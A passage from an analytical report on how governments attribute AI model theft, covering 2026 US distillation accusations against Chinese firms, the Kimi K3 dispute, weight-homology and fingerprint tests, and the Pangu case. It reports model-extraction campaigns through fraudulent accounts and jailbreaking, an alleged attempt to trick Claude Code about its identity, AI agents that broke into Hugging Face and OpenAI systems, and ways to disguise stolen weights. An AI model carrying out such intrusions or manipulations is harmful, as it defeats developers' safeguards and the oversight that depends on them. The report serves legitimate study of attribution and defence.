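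Courts could settle more cases, but few attributions to states reach court. Confessions settled Solar Sunrise, and a guilty plea settled who had broken into JPMorgan, because police could reach the people responsible. Foreign intelligence officers normally stay in their own countries, where those police can't arrest them. So the cases with the firmest answers are mostly those in which the suspected state turned out not to be involved. If Iraq had broken into the Pentagon's networks in 1998, there would probably have been no confession, and people might still be arguing about who did it.

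The public record also understates errors, because the public hears only of those that somebody corrects. Suppose that governments make 100 accusations and that outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of exposing each false one. If five are false, the chance that none is exposed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If 20 are false, it is still about 12 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows why a clean public record would be weak evidence that formal attributions are accurate.

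For the same reason, nobody outside government can check how often "high confidence" attributions are right. A weather forecaster who forecasts a 90 per cent chance of rain on 100 days can count how many of those days it rained. With cyber operations, nobody publishes who was actually responsible, and even the intelligence agencies may never find out. Stanciuc writes that corrections like the one to the QTFY announcement are rare. That might mean that the announcements are usually right, or that few people can find the mistakes.

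The errors over Iraq, JPMorgan, TV5Monde and the water pump are therefore weak evidence of how often formal attributions are wrong, because no government had publicly accused a state in any of these cases. The errors were also made quickly. The Illinois report came two days after the pump failed, whereas Britain and the United States waited almost eight months before blaming Russia for NotPetya. A delay that long would presumably have given investigators time to call Mimlitz.

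More time helps most when investigators still have evidence to check. It helps less if the evidence would mislead every analyst, as Turla's use of Iranian servers could have done, or if several agencies rely on the same bad source. Governments also become committed to a suspicion once officials have briefed it to a president or a newspaper, though Solar Sunrise suggests they can still change their minds before they accuse anyone publicly.

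Only the QTFY case bears directly on formal attributions, because the mistake was in an official announcement that named a foreign state. The investigation went back to 2018, and an FBI agent had set out its findings in a sworn affidavit, but the error probably arose when somebody condensed the affidavit into a list for the press. Every government that announces an attribution has to summarize its evidence, and the officials who draft the announcement may not be the ones who know the evidence. Because the court had unsealed the affidavit, anyone could compare it with the announcement. Otherwise, the Senate and NASA might still be on the list of victims.

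## The 2026 US accusations that Chinese firms copied AI models

In 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. It did not accuse them of stealing model weights. The companies allegedly collected the answers through accounts that broke the American developers' rules, so they would not have needed to break into anyone's network.

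These accusations are still the closest precedent for an announcement that a state has stolen a model's weights. As in a theft of weights, the property at issue is the abilities of a leading American AI model, and most of the evidence is in the developers' private records. The accusations also raise the question of whether the Chinese government is responsible for what Chinese companies did. Distillation should be easier to document than theft, because every query runs on the developer's own machines, which can record it, while a thief who copies weights may leave few traces.

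### Anthropic's disclosure in February

On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying the abilities of its Claude models. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence.

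| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timings that fitted its public product plans |

Some of the evidence came from how the accounts behaved. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised bursts. In many of these requests, they asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is more useful for training a model than the answer alone.

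Anthropic published a description of its evidence rather than the evidence itself, although it wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The description included one prompt that approximated those Anthropic had seen, but no account names, network addresses or real requests.

They had good reason to want more, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and the companies had bought it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This hides the customers, much as a hop point hides an intruder, and only the metadata can show which requests came from Moonshot. Anyone could frame the company by copying a name from a public profile, but it is hard to see who would do so across 3.4 million exchanges.

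Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek that month of distilling OpenAI's models.

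### The White House memo and the State Department cable

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memo on "adversarial distillation". Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* reports that he accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of extracting abilities from American models through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

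Kratsios said the United States "has evidence" of these campaigns. The memo made the slightly weaker claim that the government had information indicating them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers about attempts to distil their models. The White House did not reply when Security Management, a trade magazine, asked for more details about the threat.

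Some readers will have misunderstood what the memo alleged. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that foreign entities were "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract the models, which would have been a cyber intrusion and perhaps a theft of model weights.

The memo blamed companies in general terms, and the State Department then named some. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported on a diplomatic cable that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The department may have had its own evidence, or it may have repeated Anthropic's findings. Since Anthropic had said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, outsiders could not count the cable as an independent accusation.

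### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, compared it with Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model Anthropic offered to the public.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Fable, to build K3. He called this "stealing proprietary US technology". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, and that he presented no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable's answers.

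AI experts quickly objected. Some called the accusations "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The copyright point is about whether "theft" is the right word, since Moonshot could have trained K3 on millions of Fable's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms of use, without stealing anything in the legal sense.

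The critics were right that evidence was missing, but as in the Sony case, this did not show that the accusation was false. Their best argument against the accusation itself was that Moonshot had too little time to copy Fable. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

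### Was there enough time?

Xian's dates left out Fable's first release. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that release on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all access over export control concerns, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). The public could use Fable for about 18 days before K3's launch. Anyone who collected Fable's answers in the first three days had about five weeks to train on them.

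A few customers, including the payments company Stripe, had tested Fable even earlier, and Anthropic quoted them in its launch announcement. Nobody has published evidence that Moonshot gained access through such a customer.

Five weeks is still far too short to build a model like K3 from nothing, but distillation can begin partway through training. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which takes most of the computing power. They then train it on a much smaller set of good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Another model's answers are most useful during fine-tuning or shortly before it.

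Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a fine-tuning set has roughly a million prompts with high-quality answers. A rough calculation shows whether Moonshot could have collected and used that many of Fable's answers in July.

If each of the million answers were 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 10 billion tokens. At Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost about $500,000. A million requests spread over 14 days and 20,000 accounts is fewer than four per account per day.

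Training on the answers would be quick as well. Only about 104 billion of K3's parameters are active for any one token, according to a commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 104 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ calculations

A thousand AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, would finish one pass in a little over four hours. Even if the real process were ten times slower, it would take less than two days.

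Computing power was therefore not the obstacle, though the work after fine-tuning might have been. Lambert describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process in which developers generate and filter more data and then run extensive reinforcement learning. He also thinks Fable is too expensive to use during reinforcement learning and would not help much there. He concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a source of training data.

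The LessWrong essay draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same public facts. It argues that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", was clearly part of K3's success but far from all of it. It mentions one possible clue, which is that a tester found K3 oddly weak at hacking tasks, which Fable refuses to do. Training on Fable's answers might leave such a gap, but so could Moonshot putting less effort into hacking tasks.

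When Anthropic's filters flagged a request to Fable as part of a distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Besides obtaining a record of Moonshot's requests to Fable, investigators would therefore have to check which model had answered them.

The timing makes it very unlikely that K3 got most of its abilities from Fable, though Fable could still have made a smaller contribution late in training. The timing is not evidence against distillation from earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for many months. Anthropic had already reported 3.4 million exchanges by February. Kratsios's accusation would have been easier to defend if he had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude without naming Fable.

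### The September advisory

The government made its fullest accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about distillation by Chinese companies (numbered AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC, 2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. Three of them, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, were not among the companies Anthropic had named in February.

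The agencies said the companies reached American models through resellers known in China as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions, bought in bulk, among teams of developers. When a model's provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The software also checked the quality of the answers, in case the provider was deliberately sending worse ones. The agencies also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

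The agencies repeated Kratsios's claim about K3 under their own names. They wrote that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", and listed 18 American models they said it had used and the skills it wanted, such as mathematics and software engineering. This gave the accusation more weight than one official's post on X.

The agencies gave outsiders little more to check in the Moonshot case. They published no account names, dates of requests or sample exchanges for it, and did not say how they knew that Fable's answers had gone into K3. "Significant" might describe the amount of data that Moonshot collected or the difference the data made to K3. Records of requests could establish the amount, but showing the difference would require Moonshot's training records or a source inside the company.

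Even the records of requests may no longer exist. Anthropic's policy for Fable was to keep all traffic for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. Under that policy, it would have deleted the requests from before K3's launch by the middle of August, more than three weeks before the advisory came out. Investigators may well have preserved the relevant ones in time, since Kratsios made his accusation while the July records were still available, but nobody has said so publicly.

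Outsiders could at least check the lists of models against public release dates, which reveal mistakes. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Three of the 12 came out after that period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. R1 came out in January 2025, before at least eight of the models supposedly used to train it. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, which might explain part of the list, but the stated period is still wrong.

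Moonshot's list has problems too. It names one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, although the agencies were complaining about the extraction of "restricted proprietary" abilities.

These mistakes look like errors in compiling a summary, as in the Justice Department's list of QTFY's victims, and do not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent. But nobody has unsealed an affidavit against Moonshot, so readers cannot check the underlying evidence about Fable.

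The agencies also claimed that distillation was "the critical core" of the six companies' work. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because a company could send millions of requests and gain little from them. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also thinks some of DeepSeek's use of Claude involved very few samples, probably for a minor experiment. By his estimate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported would be about 15 per cent of a typical fine-tuning set.

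### What "likely awareness" says about the state

The agencies accused six companies and wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not claim that the government had told the companies to distil anything. On the standard scale for US intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies were using that scale, they allowed a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know about the campaigns.

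Awareness can mean very little, since any official in Beijing who read the technology news after Anthropic's disclosure in February would have known of the allegation. The agencies did not say which officials knew, when they found out, or whether they knew about particular campaigns or only that Chinese companies commonly used distillation.

To show that the government directed the copying, the agencies would have needed evidence that it took part in the decision, such as an instruction to Moonshot or state funding that depended on copying a particular American model. On Healey's scale of state responsibility, a government that knows about an operation and does nothing is several steps away from one that orders it. Similarly, under the legal rules, a state is not responsible for a private company's conduct merely because it tolerates that conduct.

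The advisory therefore falls short of the public attributions governments made against Russia over NotPetya and SolarWinds. It names companies and the country they are based in, and says only that the Chinese government probably knew. Some press coverage lost this distinction. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* blames China in its headline, although the article names the six companies and repeats the words "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by political leaders. Encouragement is a stronger charge than awareness because it means the leaders wanted the companies to do it.

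A government that announced a theft of model weights could easily cause the same confusion. If it had evidence against a Norland AI company but none about Norland's government, it could accurately call the company "Norland-based", but many headline writers would shorten that to "Norland".

### China's reply

China's state press answered the July accusation within days. *US politicians' hype about Kimi K3 distilling Fable is amateurish* (2026), in the science ministry's newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused American officials of routinely complaining of stolen intellectual property and then sanctioning Chinese companies, so that the attacker appears to be the victim.

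It argued that a developer could not reach K3's level of performance by distillation, just as a pupil who copies homework does not get top marks. It also said that Moonshot had published a technical report on K3's new design, which made the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, while American companies like Anthropic keep their models closed.

Both arguments address a stronger accusation than Kratsios needed to make. A model's design is largely separate from the data its developers train it on, so Moonshot could have invented an excellent new design and also trained the model partly on Claude's answers. The reply does count against the American agencies' later claim that distillation was the core of Moonshot's work. Moonshot's openness also has limits. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, publishing K3's weights would allow closer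 study of the model, but the weights do not come with a list of the data used to produce them.

Fudan University in Shanghai published a more political reading of the April memo, arguing that the campaign against distillation reflected American unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models. That may be true, but the accusations could still be accurate.

### Summits, sanctions and motive

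The American accusations tended to come at politically useful moments. Kratsios issued his memo three weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing on 14 May. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Trump was expected to press for economic concessions there. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them.

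The link to penalties was even closer in July. Within hours of Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Just Security published a proposal to use both in stages against distillation. A government that wants to impose penalties needs an accusation to justify them, so it has a reason to make one even if the evidence is poor.

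The timing before the summit is harder to interpret. An accusation might give Trump something to bargain with, but it might also spoil the meeting, which would be a reason not to make one. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the April plan would frighten Chinese developers and called it "a little governmental fist-shaking".

A motive to accuse makes an accusation weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose officials would accuse Moonshot in 90 per cent of cases where it had distilled Fable, and would mistakenly accuse it in 30 per cent of cases where it had not. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and somebody who started at even odds should move to a 75 per cent probability that Moonshot distilled Fable. If a wish for sanctions led officials to accuse an innocent Moonshot 60 per cent of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability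 to 60 per cent.

The accusation would still count slightly in favour of guilt, but it would lose most of its value as evidence. Authenticated records showing that Moonshot's accounts received Fable's answers in early July would be good evidence that Moonshot had collected them, whatever Bessent planned to do next.

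## What would show that a state holds stolen model weights

Anthropic could count Moonshot's requests, but a developer has no record of who uses a stolen copy of its weights, because the copy can run anywhere. A government that says Norland holds the model is therefore making a claim about computers it probably cannot observe.

### The links in the claim

A claim that a state holds stolen model weights is true only if someone acting for that state broke in, reached the weights and copied them out. The state must also have ended up with a complete copy that it can run.

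Malware, stolen passwords and logins from unfamiliar machines all suggest a break-in. When there wasn't one, the cause is often an employee or contractor doing something unusual, like the one who logged in to the Illinois water utility from Russia. A real break-in can also have nothing to do with a state. Researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The intruder can also be an AI agent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

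A company may encrypt its model weights and keep them on separate systems, so an intruder who gets into its network may not reach them. The best evidence that the intruder did would be a record of a hijacked account opening the weight files or using the key that decrypts them. Staff do both in their ordinary work, so investigators would have to show that the intruder was using the account at the time.

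A model's size helps investigators judge whether anyone copied it out. Leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent (RAND, 2024). A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. To send that much in two eight-hour nights, Norland's hackers would need about 280 megabits per second. A large company's connection could carry that, but its traffic records ought to show it. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the model's quality somewhat but cut the total to 500 gigabytes. If the records show that only 100 gigabytes left, the hackers almost certainly did not send a complete copy over the network.

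An encrypted file exactly the size of the weights might be a backup or training data. Investigators would have a much stronger case if they found the file on a server the intruders had rented and its contents matched the original weights. A lack of network traffic showing a transfer does not rule out theft, because an insider could carry the weights out on a disk.

To show that the intruders worked for Norland, investigators need the same evidence as in any other attribution, such as servers, habits and intercepted messages. As in other cases, the intruders could instead have worked for a criminal gang, a competing company, or another state that planted Norland's tools. But thieves can also sell weights, so Norland might have bought its stolen copy from a gang it never instructed.

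According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the plan of how the model's numbers fit together. RAND thought it was harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer could remember it. A thief might also work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

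Whether Norland can use its copy depends mostly on whether the copy is complete and unencrypted. The files might also contain an older or half-trained version instead of the model the government names. An intercepted conversation between Norland's engineers or the appearance of a recognisable copy of the model in Norland could settle this.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose that analysts estimate each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. They put the break-in at 0.95, and the chance that the intruders reached the weights and copied them out at 0.6. They put the chance that the intruders worked for Norland at 0.9, and the chance that Norland has a complete, usable copy at 0.8. Multiplying these illustrative numbers gives the chance that the whole claim is true:

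0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The whole claim is more likely false than true, even though no single estimate is below 60 per cent. If the analysts would be just as sure of the culprit had nothing been copied, the chance that Norland broke in is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. A government could therefore be fairly confident that a state broke in, even when the chance that the state holds the weights is below 50 per cent.

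The calculation also shows which evidence is worth looking for:

| | Break-in | Copied out | For Norland | Usable copy | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Better evidence of who did it | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Records show the weights leaving | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| An agent also sees the model running in Norland | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

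Nearly perfect evidence about who the hackers were adds only four points to the probability that the state holds the weights, because the evidence that the weights were copied is the weakest part of the case. An intelligence agency that is good at identifying hackers might put its effort into the question that matters least here.

Real evidence would bear on more than one column. A report from a trustworthy agent who saw the model running would also make it more likely that the break-in and the copying happened, so the last row probably understates the total. The estimates are also uncertain. If the 0.6 could as easily be 0.4 or 0.8, the starting total could be anywhere from 27 to 55 per cent.

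Norland might also have obtained a copy another way, such as through a leak. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that when the original story is false, the chance that Norland holds a copy rises from 41 to 44 per cent.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If a Norland company publishes the weights of a suspicious model, the victim can download them and compare them with its own. This works well because developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it, and traces of those numbers remain after training.

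*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests based on the random numbers from which a model's training begins. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units. Their order is arbitrary, because a developer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. There is therefore no particular reason for the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in another that began from different random numbers. The two will usually be alike, however, if one model is a further-trained copy of the other.

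The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairs keep the original order. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original model.

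They also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. They compared the two models at four points in training, using four tests each time. One of the 16 p-values, 0.027, fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, and chance alone would produce about that many.

These tests can separate theft from distillation. A model distilled from another model's answers starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent even if it behaves very similarly. If K3's weights matched those of a Claude model, distillation could not explain the match.

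A thief can try to disguise a copied model by shuffling its units after training, which defeats the exact tests. Zhu and colleagues built another test that lines up the units first and also works on models with different architectures. Its p-values are not guaranteed to be valid, but they behaved as valid p-values should on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test still detected a relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

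Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested five methods for detecting whether two models' weights are related. They used a public benchmark and set each method to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. The weakest method found 37 per cent of the related pairs, and their own found all of them. But a benchmark contains mostly ordinary copies, and a state's engineers might disguise a stolen copy better.

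Disguising a copied model without damaging it seems difficult. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to two models until they did little better than guessing on a standard knowledge test, but the researchers' measure of similarity still stayed above 99 per cent of its maximum. They also replaced one model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and retrained the model. Their test detected no match after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but it detected an overwhelming match after 3.3 billion, once the model had relearned what its tokens meant.

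A thief might instead plant a false flag by making the stolen weights look like another model's. *SELF* (2025) describes an attempt to retrain Llama 2 so that its fingerprint would resemble that of Qwen 2.5, an unrelated model. The fingerprint stayed close to the original even after extensive retraining had badly degraded the model.

The random numbers a model starts training from also leave traces in its behaviour. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models and found that each strongly favoured certain tokens. In one model, a single token was the top prediction for about 10 per cent of the inputs. A different random start changed which token was favoured. The preference persists through training, and Li and colleagues used it to tell apart models that differed only in their random start.

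With evidence this strong, chance is less of a worry than the possibility that somebody compared the wrong file or that the two models have a common ancestor. Zhang and Goldstein's method can show that two models are related, but not which came from which or whether both descend from a third. If the victim and the Norland company had both built on the same free model, their weights would match without any theft.

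Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the test, because the victim will not want to publish its own weights. The victim could show them privately to an independent laboratory. It might not have to reveal the whole model, because Zhang and Goldstein compare one pair of matrices (tables of weights) at a time and usually need only the table that turns tokens into numbers.

### The Pangu dispute

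In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building one of its models from a competitor's weights. Conditions for cross-checking were nearly ideal because both models were public, but people still disagreed about how to interpret the numbers.

Huawei had released the model, Pangu Pro MoE, on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. HonestAGI's paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Huawei had made it by converting an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, into a mixture-of-experts model, a process developers call upcycling.

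Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers were spread in each of the four matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Doing this for every layer gave them four curves running from the model's first layer to its last. They then compared Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, where 1 would mean curves of identical shape. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

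Some evidence supports the method. It produced nearly identical curves for models when developers had openly built one from the other, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own. In Zhang and Goldstein's later benchmark, it identified 99.2 per cent of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unrelated ones.

But 0.927 is a correlation, not a 92.7 per cent chance of copying. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so unrelated models can share a general trend. The usual scores of 0.3 to 0.7 suggest that many do. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often an unrelated pair would score above 0.9. Scores within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

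*Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that models in the same series scored higher in its tests because they shared an architecture and a training process, and that a measure like HonestAGI's partly lost its ability to tell them apart. If Huawei had followed Alibaba's design and training methods closely, that might have raised the score even if it copied no weights. This explanation is less convincing when comparing a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one, because their designs differ more.

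Huawei's AI laboratory replied on 5 July, a day after the accusation, that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's supporters could also cite the Alibaba copyright notice that zhangxinyue (2025) reported in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had used other open-source code and followed the licences. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but not that it copied weights, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without touching its weights.

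The accusers did not help their case. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* described their analysis as anonymous and noted that somebody had since deleted it from the code-sharing site GitHub. The accusers also went well beyond their statistics by asserting that the model's main developers probably knew of their misconduct. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that a former employee separately claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen. This insider's account might be more valuable than the correlation, but only if somebody could confirm who the employee was and what they had seen.

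Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin". The correlation makes some relationship to Qwen quite likely, but it does not rule out every other explanation.

Even a proven match would not have shown a break-in, since Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for anyone to download. A match with a model whose developer had kept the weights secret would be far more incriminating, because somebody must have taken or leaked them. It would show almost at once that the weights had been copied and were usable, but not who had broken in or whether Norland's government knew.

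### When outsiders can only ask questions

If a Norland company sold access to its model without publishing the weights, investigators could still send the model questions and study its answers, but those answers would be much weaker evidence than the weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared the predictions of models whose history they knew. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did, even though Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2. Someone judging by predictions alone would have misidentified which models were related.

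Fingerprints based on a model's writing can also change with the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that when one model takes over a conversation from another, it picks up some of the first model's style. After such a handover, a classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek posing as Claude Sonnet fell from 97 to 72 per cent.

The same paper proposes a better test, which compares each answer with new ones the genuine model gives in the same conversation. It wrongly rejected the genuine model 5.6 per cent of the time and detected 81 per cent of substitutes. If those rates held for a stolen model, a true copy would pass 94.4 per cent of the time and a different model 19 per cent. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, the same as the code match in the earlier calculation. A fail would be good evidence against an unaltered copy, but Norland could make a real copy fail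 by training it a little further. A distilled model might also pass more often than an unrelated one.

A developer can get stronger evidence from the order of its model's training data. A model tends to memorize later training data better than earlier data, so what a copy has memorized should reflect the original's training order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into an exact statistical test. But the test needs either a great deal of text from the suspect model or several extra models trained for comparison. Outsiders could repeat it only if the developer disclosed part of its training data, which many developers prefer to keep secret.

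Developers can also fingerprint a model in advance by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. If Norland's model gave the same answer, distillation would be an unlikely explanation, unless somebody had happened to ask that question while collecting the original model's answers.

But some planted fingerprints stop working after further training. *DNF* (2026) reports that the success rate of one kind, HashChain, fell to 0 per cent after two more rounds of training, while another, IF, still worked every time. *KinGuard* (2026) found that a version of IF became unreliable after further training and quickly disappeared when the model was merged with another. Each paper also promotes its own fingerprint. A missing fingerprint would therefore be weak evidence that Norland's model did not use stolen weights.

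### Why two models may behave alike

Similar answers have several possible causes, and only some of them involve copied weights:

| Why Norland's model resembles the original | Related weights? | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Norland stole a copy | Yes | Evidence of the theft itself |
| Norland used a copy that somebody else leaked | Yes | Earlier copies in circulation |
| Norland distilled the original | No | The developer's records of requests |
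| Both models trained on much the same text | No | Other models with the same habits |
| Norland's engineers reached similar results independently | No | Norland's own training records |

RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably a second, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, and found that it derived from Meta's Llama 2, but their test could not have shown who leaked it.

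Two models can closely resemble each other without theft, because developers train on much of the same public internet, which now contains many answers by well-known models. A Norland model that identified itself as the victim's product might have learned the name from web pages. Zhang and Goldstein cite a 2025 study which found that models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

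The dispute over K3 centred on behaviour and timing for much the same reason. Such evidence could make distillation more or less plausible, but a claim that a state holds stolen weights needs evidence that distinguishes a copy of the model from an imitation.

### A model that nobody outside can reach

Norland's military might run the model only on its own computers and never let an outsider use it. Investigators would then have no published weights to compare with the originals and no answers from the model to study. An intelligence service that stole a model may be most likely to keep it private like this, since publishing it would expose the theft and give everyone else the same advantage.

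The victim's government would have to rely on agents, intercepts or its own access to Norland's network. These sources could still produce technical proof. An exact match between a few thousand consecutive weights and the original would be almost impossible by chance, so an agent would not need to bring out all 2 terabytes. The match would prove that Norland had that part of the file, but not that it had the rest. The public would also have to trust that the sample came from Norland.

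A sudden improvement in Norland's hacking or weapons research would be much weaker evidence, because its scientists might have made their own discovery or be using one of the many good models that anyone can download.

### How much weak security proves

The RAND study also defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who look for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and many insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. RAND based the study partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for leading AI companies.

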